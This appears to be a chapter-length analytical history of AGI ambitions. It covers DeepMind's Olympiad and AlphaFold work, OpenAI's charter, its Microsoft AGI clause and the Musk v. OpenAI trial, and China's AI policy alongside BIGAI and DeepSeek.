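The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each. DeepMind attempted the problems in 2024 with specialised systems and in 2025 with a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof for algebra and number theory, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry | Gemini Deep Think |
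| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | The official wording |
| Time | Up to three days for some problems | The contestants' limit, two sessions of four and a half hours |
| Solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28, a silver medal and one point short of gold | 35, exactly enough for gold |

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It was based on AlphaZero and treated proving as a game, with each step a move and a finished proof a win. It already depended on a general model, Gemini, which DeepMind had used to translate huge numbers of practice problems into Lean.

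Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the Olympiad's own markers graded them. The two years had different problems, so the scores alone don't prove much. Better evidence that the two kinds of work were merging is that a general model could write such proofs at all, in the time allowed and without people translating the problems into formal language. DeepMind had still specialised the model, though, by training it further on mathematical reasoning and giving it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. People also had to check its proofs by reading them, whereas a computer can verify a proof written in Lean.

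In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says that Deep Think turns a problem into formal language and works on it until the proof checks out. He probably misspoke, since that describes AlphaProof, and the endnote to his remark cites the AlphaProof paper.

### How much of the gap has closed

In 2016 a laboratory that wanted a Go champion, a protein predictor and a translator had to build three systems. Now engineers often start from one general model and train it further for the job, as DeepMind did for the mathematical Olympiad. Improving that model for paying customers is largely the same work that people hoping for AGI would do anyway. This partly supports Pennachin and Goertzel's objection to building abilities in isolation, since in mathematics, at least, general models have started to outperform specialised ones.

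In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger came after ChatGPT had caught the company off guard, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. The laboratory founded to build AGI was now responsible for Google's main AI product. Hassabis says there is "no doubt" that such models will form the backbone of any future AGI, though he thinks a few more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer may be needed.

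Proteins are the best evidence on the other side. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis spun out of DeepMind in 2021, is still building specialised models. In a February 2026 technical report, as summarised in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), the company claims that its own model is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to small molecules. Nobody there seems to think that a chatbot would be enough for this work. Hassabis told Manyika that language models couldn't play chess even at an amateur level, years after AlphaZero had learned in a few hours to beat every human.

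The gap between general and specialised systems seems to have closed for problems that people can state in words and that have plenty of written examples. It remains where the data are measurements and the answer is a shape. Even there, a general model can call on a specialised program, much as Nilsson predicted in 1995, which would make building that program part of the same enterprise.

### A Nobel Prize for a narrow system

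In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The highest honour anyone at DeepMind has won was therefore for a specialised system, which biologists would have valued equally if a company with no interest in AGI had made it. That year's physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, which is closer to the aim of building general systems, but neither had to be building AGI to earn it.

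DeepMind's pursuit of prestige counts against the view that building AGI is a separate enterprise from AI research. The company published in *Nature* and *Science*, won contests run by outsiders, and wanted the same recognition as other scientists. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that when the Atari paper came out, Hassabis told his staff in a toast that the technology would one day win them a Nobel Prize.

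It's less clear what AlphaFold was for. The argument that it was a step towards AGI is that it took the idea of learning a guide to an enormous search from AlphaGo. But ideas mostly passed from the general work to the protein work, and AlphaFold 2's triangle updates and sequence alignments have no obvious part in Gemini. By Hassabis's own plan, AlphaFold belonged to step two, and DeepMind did it before finishing step one.

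Hodson gives reasons to think that such projects justified the laboratory. He describes favourable publicity as a source of leverage over Google that needed constant renewal, and counts the first AlphaFold among the marvels that supplied it. One Google employee dismissed DeepMind's claims of saving energy in Google's data centres as PR meant to show that it added value. AlphaFold must have helped in the same way, and DeepMind had a strong reason to look useful because it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. But pleasing sponsors doesn't explain why Hassabis picked proteins. He says a biologist friend at Cambridge got him interested in the problem in the 1990s, long before he had sponsors.

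DeepMind also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free, and Hassabis says about three million researchers use AlphaFold. He told the Stanford audience that releasing the structures was obviously right, partly because the training data had come from public science. A company focused on profit would have kept at least some of the structures private, although releasing them was also excellent publicity.

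AlphaFold looks most like an end in itself for Hassabis, and AGI like a larger version of the same thing. According to Mint's profile, he was always more interested in step two of DeepMind's mission, using intelligence to solve other problems. *Book Review*, millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography, divides him into a gamer who wants to win, a scientist who wants to understand nature, and a visionary who wants to benefit everyone. AlphaFold suited all three, but predicting protein structures would not have addressed Legg's concern with superintelligence.

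The sceptics Hodson interviewed would probably be harsher, and say that if games and simulations were never going to lead to AGI, then the useful by-products are the achievement, and the general aim was mainly a way to recruit and inspire the people who made them. DeepMind's merger with mainstream language-model research partly supports this view, because its current route to AGI is not the one it started on. But the reinforcement learning that DeepMind developed on games is now a standard part of training general models.

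In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said he made the change because AGI was so close. In the conversation with Manyika, published earlier that year, he had said that existing systems weren't close to it. By October he expected it within two to three years. Reuters noted that Google's flagship model was late and that several senior researchers were leaving, so he may have had other reasons for the change. Jumper had already left for Anthropic, whose main product is a general model.

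Hassabis also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic, which he still runs. In May it had raised $2.1 billion from investors including Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). It planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year.

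## OpenAI, its charter, its investors and the court record

Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, was worried when Google bought it in 2014. On 11 December 2015 he helped to launch a rival, OpenAI, with Sam Altman (who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator), the software engineer Greg Brockman, the neural-network researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. He sued OpenAI in 2024. The case, Musk v. OpenAI, revealed emails, contracts and private notes that laboratories normally keep confidential, so outsiders can compare the founders' public reasons with their private ones in unusual detail.

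### A nonprofit to rival Google

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement didn't use the term AGI. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote that existing systems were impressive but narrow, and that in the extreme case AI would match people on virtually every intellectual task. They couldn't say when this would happen, but by then they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

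Altman had been blunter in private, writing to Musk in May 2015 that humanity would almost definitely develop AI whatever anyone did, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would get start-up pay if it succeeded. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He stated this aim privately before there was a company to promote, so it was sincere in at least that sense. He also raised rivalry with Google and the prospect of money in the same emails.

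OpenAI's commitment to openness was more temporary than the public could have known. The announcement promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Sutskever told the other founders that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever was answering an essay that warned open publication could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system, so his reason for eventual secrecy wasn't commercial.

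Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract top talent, and he drafted a sentence admitting that the pay was lower than what others would offer. The published version says instead that the work is difficult. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless" compared with the budgets of Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to Fortune (2024), which relied on OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

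MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on the site leaves out "safely".

### The charter of 2018

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 and still in force, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at most economically valuable work. Because it describes work rather than minds, the definition is close to Nilsson's idea of a machine that can do the tasks people get paid for. It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or who measures it.

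OpenAI said its main fiduciary duty, or legal duty of loyalty, was to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources and promised to limit conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also warned that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns. This warning made public part of what Sutskever had written two years earlier.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. Drug companies and car makers don't promise to help their rivals in this way. The promise is the clearest sign in OpenAI's publications that its founders thought they were doing something other than ordinary AI research. But OpenAI judges for itself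 whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does.

OpenAI's daily work looked much less distinctive. In the same month Jack Clark, its communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, submitted written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. Clark (2018) said that much of OpenAI's research was about advancing AI "in specific areas", and gave the example of a system that played the video game Dota 2. DeepMind was doing similar work with Go and Atari games. Sutskever regarded the games as a route to AGI, because a program that plays against copies of itself always faces an opponent at its own level and so never runs out of things to learn.

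### Why they wanted a company

Sutskever argued for more money in two emails in mid-2017. He wrote that a large cluster had previously let a lab run many experiments at once, which was only a small advantage, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so it could be perhaps a hundred times bigger without taking longer. That made the smallest useful cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million, and to spend exponentially more each year. He thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

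Brockman wrote down a three-stage plan that July: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, with question marks for the date. OpenAI had no product at the time and nobody owned valuable shares in it, so these emails are good evidence that the founders wanted a company partly because they believed AGI required one.

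The founders could not agree on who would control the planned for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, their go-between, reported in September that Musk was fairly firm about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. That month he registered a corporation for this purpose. Sutskever then wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure would let Musk become the dictator. He asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

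Musk left the board in February 2018, after arguing that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with his car company, Tesla. OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails as part of its defence against his lawsuit, and it naturally chose ones that helped its case. Still, Musk had already written in November 2015 that the nonprofit structure didn't seem optimal, and that a standard company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better.

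### Returns with a ceiling

OpenAI (2019) announced the company in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" business controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything more belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and staff signed agreements accepting that the charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

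Few start-ups return 100 times an investment, so a cap at that level matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI used the cap to decide in advance who would own the proceeds of AGI, and wrote that it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its backers. It also wrote that it was working only on new technology, not on commercial products, and hoped to work out how to pay a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

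Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Brockman, announcing the deal for OpenAI (2019), conceded that selling a product was the most obvious way to pay for computing power, but said this "would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

Microsoft's interest in AGI was lukewarm. About a year and a half earlier its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written to colleagues that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead, although Musk was telling everyone that an AGI breakthrough was near. TechCentral.ie also quotes the chief technology officer's fear that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that the relationship had started with discounted services that Microsoft hoped would bring it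 publicity, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). By April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, he worried about repeating IBM's mistake with the personal computer in the 1980s, when IBM let a small supplier, Microsoft, keep the software and most of the profit.

The evidence on the funding test is mixed. OpenAI's first donors paid for AGI in particular, or for keeping it away from Google. Its largest investor seems to have paid for a technical lead it could sell.

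### How a definition became worth money

The word "pre-AGI" had a contract behind it, and the arrangement worked like this:

1. Microsoft received a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology.
2. The licence covered only technology from before AGI.
3. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI.
4. From then on, the new system would fall outside the licence and Microsoft's other commercial terms.

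VentureBeat reported steps 3 and 4 from OpenAI's own description, when the board had six members. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes more strongly that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology null and void. On either reading, the clause served the charter by keeping one shareholder from getting the most powerful system.

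The 2019 contract became an exhibit at the trial. It runs to 36 pages and uses the charter's definition of AGI, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), citing The Verge. Brockman's announcement of the deal had described AGI differently, as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". A program that did most office jobs slightly better than the people now doing them would satisfy the charter but fall far short of Brockman's description. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

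Such a loose definition does little harm in a mission statement, but here a decision that AGI had arrived could end a licence on which Microsoft was building its own products. OpenAI's board could therefore benefit the company at Microsoft's expense by making that decision. The technology commentator Siegler called this a huge conflict of interest.

Microsoft also had some influence over who sat on that board. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to competitors in the messages about new directors, and that one person he suggested later joined the board. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

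In 2023 the two companies apparently made the definition of AGI more precise. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under an undisclosed agreement OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder presents this as an addition to the charter's definition. OpenAI was then losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

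An accountant could at least begin to check the profit test, but it doesn't measure generality. A highly capable system might never meet it if its makers gave the system away or competitors undercut it. The test's real purpose was probably to protect investors, because OpenAI could not end the arrangement on the grounds that it had built AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay them in full.

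In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, about seven times the money. According to a footnote, the return would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four years. Asked about the memo in court, Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

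### The 2025 restructuring and the end of the clause

OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, a stake OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion, and its returns were no longer capped.

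The Foundation started with about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Under the 2019 design it would have received everything above the caps. The new arrangement gives it a large asset now, even if AGI never arrives, but a much smaller part of the proceeds if AGI is as valuable as the founders expected. This is a bigger change than the company's new name, because much of the charter concerns sharing those proceeds.

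The AGI clause survived until April 2026, in a different form:

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | The same |
| October 2025 | The contract's existing definition | OpenAI would declare it and an independent expert panel would verify it | Payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods would end, but it would keep a licence to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI |
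| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing |

The October version shows most clearly how much money depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, so if it earned $40 billion in a year, the panel's verdict would have decided which company got $8 billion of it. Siegler asked who was on the panel, and how it could recognise AGI when no one else, including the two companies, could define it.

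In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced that payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence but lost its exclusivity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud business, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear the AGI clause.

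OpenAI and Microsoft had apparently not agreed on what AGI was. They dropped the question from their contract because leaving it open had become too expensive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concluded that the concept now mattered almost only as a story.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and Microsoft of helping them. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. The trial took place in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

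Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". His emails support this account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also testified that he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm as long as it had a profit limit and it closed once someone had "figured out" AGI. That testimony is harder to reconcile with the majority stake he wanted in 2017.

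Altman told the jury that the founders believed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). An email Sutskever sent at the time confirms that this was a real objection. But it also shows that he and Brockman had doubts about Altman's motives, doubts that Altman did not mention in his testimony.

The documents that emerged before the trial include entries from Brockman's diary, according to The Verge. In 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In another note he wrote that if the founders professed commitment to the nonprofit and turned it into a benefit corporation three months later, it would have been a lie. Musk's lawyers offered such lines as proof of greed and deceit. OpenAI replied that the lawyers had taken them out of context, since the founders were then negotiating over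 a for-profit that Musk himself wanted.

Brockman had little reason to invent a wish for money when writing only for himself, so his note about $1 billion is strong evidence that he wanted money. It doesn't show that this was his only motive, since his plans for computing power date from the same months and are just as private. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which makes wealth a weaker explanation in his case, though ambition and influence remain possible motives.

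Nadella said the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination he said he knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants it had made or research it had produced. Both statements can be true because the nonprofit's wealth was in shares.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed Musk's claims.

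After the result, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", a reference to xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023. Musk said the only open question was when the theft had happened, and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports both reactions. xAI's appeal against OpenAI, which made news that summer, is part of a separate case about trade secrets.

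### Is the product still a means?

OpenAI began selling access to its language models in June 2020, less than a year after Brockman wrote that a product would mean a change of focus. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Annualised revenue usually means the latest month multiplied by twelve, so $70 billion would be about $5.8 billion a month. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the Axios figure, and such a steep rise in a few weeks calls for some caution.

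Much of the money goes on computing. Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026 include $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, some of it from revenue sharing, as Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

OpenAI says that its sales and its mission support each other. It writes in *Our structure* that its new form of company ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". Customers pay for the computers that make the next model more capable. OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt to AI, which is a reason to release systems gradually. The emails from 2017 support the argument about money, because the founders had concluded they needed billions long before they had anything to sell.

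Critics think OpenAI has become like other technology companies. Exame writes that revenue, infrastructure and market share have pushed AGI aside. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) read them as giving AGI less weight than the charter had. OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions collaborating with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems, but reserves the right to update the company's positions as it learns more.

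In a 2019 post, Brockman assumed that a product would be separate from the research. That was true of the software he had in mind, since he wrote that AI systems still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. With a general-purpose language model the two overlap, as they now do at DeepMind, so most of OpenAI's research could serve either purpose.

OpenAI's work that doesn't make a model more general is more revealing. It includes adverts in ChatGPT, which the company began testing in early 2026, and planned consumer devices. These could still pay for research, as Goertzel's bioinformatics work did, but Goertzel's customers didn't own shares in his ideas, whereas OpenAI's investors own shares in the company and have a claim on its profits whether or not it ever builds AGI. Selling the model has become OpenAI's business. That may well lead to AGI too, but since April 2026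 neither the owners' returns nor Microsoft's licence has depended on building it.

### The claim of September 2026

Brockman announced the era of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra without defining the term. The evidence that drew most attention was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra saturated the test, but ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one comparable with other models' scores.

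Neither score shows whether Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI, because that definition is about economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. To show that Astra meets the definition, OpenAI would have to compare it with people across most kinds of paid work and test whether it can do that work without supervision.

The timing is a reason for suspicion, because OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and prospective shareholders might like to hear that AGI has arrived. Brockman may also have believed that it had. He has been trying to build AGI since 2015, and Astra can do many things that would have astonished him then.

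If OpenAI had formally made the same claim a year earlier, under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to examine Astra, and its approval would have ended the payments to Microsoft. But the clause had stopped applying four months before Brockman spoke, so OpenAI no longer had a contractual duty to announce AGI, and no panel was responsible for checking the claim.

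## China's AGI laboratories and the state's policy on AI

OpenAI and DeepMind came to depend on American technology companies for money and computers. If that dependence produced the divide between general and applied AI, the divide should look different in China. The Chinese government sets national targets for the use of AI and supports an institute that aims to build general intelligence. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory with that aim, started with money from a hedge fund.

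### The AI Plus plan

The main statement of China's AI policy is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 26 August 2025. According to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), officials are to promote AI in science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

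The Chinese text sets a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 for new smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and similar applications, rising to more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The sentences with these figures don't define penetration, so it could mean a share of people, firms or devices.

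None of these targets concerns AGI. The term doesn't appear in the section on aims and dates, or, it seems, in the rest of the plan. The closest the State Council came was to encourage research on "various AI paths", in the words of a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that translates Chinese policy documents. That allows work on general AI without committing anyone to it.

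In April 2023 the Politburo, a ruling committee of the Chinese Communist Party, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. Translators disagree about the phrase. CSET used "general purpose artificial intelligence" in the title of one translation, while the Beijing institute that works on it uses "general artificial intelligence" in its English name. A Chinese official who uses the phrase could mean a machine with human abilities or a chatbot with many uses.

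Ministries and local governments have since written more detailed plans. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, call for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies and putting three to five general-purpose models into deep use in factories, alongside specialised models for every branch of industry. In this plan, general-purpose models are an input to industry, like electricity. Chongqing, a large municipality in the south-west, aimed in its December 2025 plan for 70 per cent penetration in 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and 80 per cent in 2027. Its five-year plan of July 2026 added a target for a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030.

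Adoption rates probably affect officials much as word error rates affected speech researchers, because a city government can show that its adoption rate rose from one year to the next.

### A public institute with a general aim

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) says its purpose is to find a unified theory of AI and create general intelligent agents "for Lifting Humanity". Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, lived in the United States for 28 years and in his last years there was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation helped pay for his research. In August 2020 he surprised his colleagues by moving back to China, where he took posts at two universities and at an institute that a 2025 Guardian profile described as state-sponsored.

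Zhu had worked out his approach before he left UCLA. His essay from that time, *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, describes how AI grew and then divided into disciplines such as vision, language and robotics. He wanted to reunify these disciplines, the same separate subfields whose conferences Brooks remembers.

Zhu's example of intelligence is a wild crow that has found a nut it can't crack. The crow notices that cars crush nuts, so it drops its own on the road. Fetching it in traffic is dangerous, so the crow moves to a pedestrian crossing and learns to wait until the cars stop. Nobody gives it thousands of labelled examples, and one bad mistake would kill it. He contrasts the crow with a parrot, which can repeat words without knowing what they refer to.

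Zhu describes most AI as "big data for small tasks", meaning that engineers train a program on an enormous number of examples to do one thing, such as recognise faces. He wants "small data for big tasks", where one system needs only a few examples for many different tasks because it already understands objects, causes and people's intentions. Such a system would predict a spill from a picture of a full cup on the edge of a table.

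In the abstract of his talk at *Big Task Small Data, 1001-AI*, a workshop at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, he says such a system needs two things. One is a comprehensive cognitive architecture, like those Franklin and Goertzel presented at the first AGI meetings. The other is a changing environment where the system deals with physical objects and other agents, so that it can learn by acting, as the crow does.

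Zhu thinks large language models will never reach AGI. According to *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*, a forum post that quotes the newspaper's profile of him, his team lists resourcefulness in new situations, social and physical intuition, and a grasp of cause and effect as marks of general intelligence. He regards the models' need for so much data as a sign that they lack these abilities. He isn't alone in China. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* finds that the country puts significant resources into routes to general AI other than large language models, alongside its well-known effort to build systems like ChatGPT.

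The objection has lost some force since the Guardian published its profile in September 2025, when it could cite slowing progress and the disappointing release of GPT-5. A year later GPT-6 Astra set its record on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar environments require a kind of resourcefulness. But Astra's engineers trained it on more text than any person could read, so Zhu's complaint about data still applies.

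DeepSeek's cheap and capable chatbot of January 2025 gives Zhu doubtful support, because DeepSeek saved on computing but still trained a language model on a huge amount of text. *AI gets a mind of its own*, an article sponsored by BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute, called the chatbot a welcome development for Zhu.

Zhu also defends his approach on strategic grounds. The same month, he told a forum at Peking University that the race to general AI was also a struggle over who controls the narrative. Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he wanted China to pursue several routes at once, including models of human cognition, instead of only following the American one. In 2023 he had joined China's top political advisory body, where he proposed that the country treat AI with the same urgency as a nuclear weapons programme, according to the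 Guardian profile.

Zhu addressed those appeals to the people who fund institutes like his, so they are weak evidence of his own reasons. The essay is better evidence. He was already arguing for small data and big tasks when American agencies funded him, which suggests that he took his theory to the funder who would support it on a larger scale. BIGAI passes the research test for a separate enterprise more clearly than OpenAI does, because a company selling chatbots or face recognition would have little reason to build what he describes. But his funding doesn't separate him from the rest of the field, since the Chinese state, like the American agencies, also pays for ordinary AI research.

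### DeepSeek and the hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a fund that trades shares by computer. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later it set up DeepSeek as a separate research group, according to Fortune (2025).

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview, the Chinese business publication Waves asked Liang why a trading fund would work on AGI. He said that the models had nothing directly to do with finance. Many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and had tried other fields before succeeding in trading, he said, and AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next. His main reason was curiosity about the limits of what AI can do, and he said that basic research is rarely profitable. He said that High-Flyer had a research budget and could also redirect some of the several hundred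 million yuan it gave to charity each year.

Fortune gives a more practical reason. Chinese regulators had cracked down on funds like High-Flyer, which lost money, and the firm turned towards a technology the government favoured. The two explanations are compatible. But Liang wasn't responding to the Politburo's call, because High-Flyer's announcement came about two weeks earlier.

Liang gave a second interview in July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek then had no plans to raise money, put basic technology before products, and had promised to release all its models openly. Liang said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast. He described open publication as more a matter of culture than of business, because it attracts good people and earns researchers respect, which he valued as academics do.

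Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, reads the two interviews as showing that Liang's ultimate aim was leadership in AGI and that he thought free exploration essential to it. Liang himself distinguished general from applied work, complaining that Chinese companies had for years left innovation to others and made their money from applications.

### What investors changed

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026. A transcript leaked in July made public some of what Liang told investors at an online meeting in May. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected answers from an unofficial recording. Feng (2026) points out in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript is authentic. One part has some support, because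 a month before the leak Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited a source who said Liang cared only about work that makes the models more intelligent.

If the transcript is accurate, Liang planned to reach AGI by building models that would first help DeepSeek's own staff, so that each model would speed up work on the next. He expected that whatever was useful to DeepSeek would probably be useful to customers too. He saw continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning after its training, as the main unsolved problem, and thought general intelligence would follow easily once someone solved it. DeepSeek would concentrate on a general agent and on coding. It would give lower priority to agents for finance or medicine and to reducing the false statements that language models make, which he called a product problem. These priorities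 suggest that DeepSeek's main aim was not to sell to hospitals or banks.

He also rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needed to make sales. "The government won't give me a single cent," he said. He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses that year, and thought that even if progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive as a listed company that sold access to its models. He told investors he expected only reasonable profits for the industry, which suggests that he meant it or didn't much need them.

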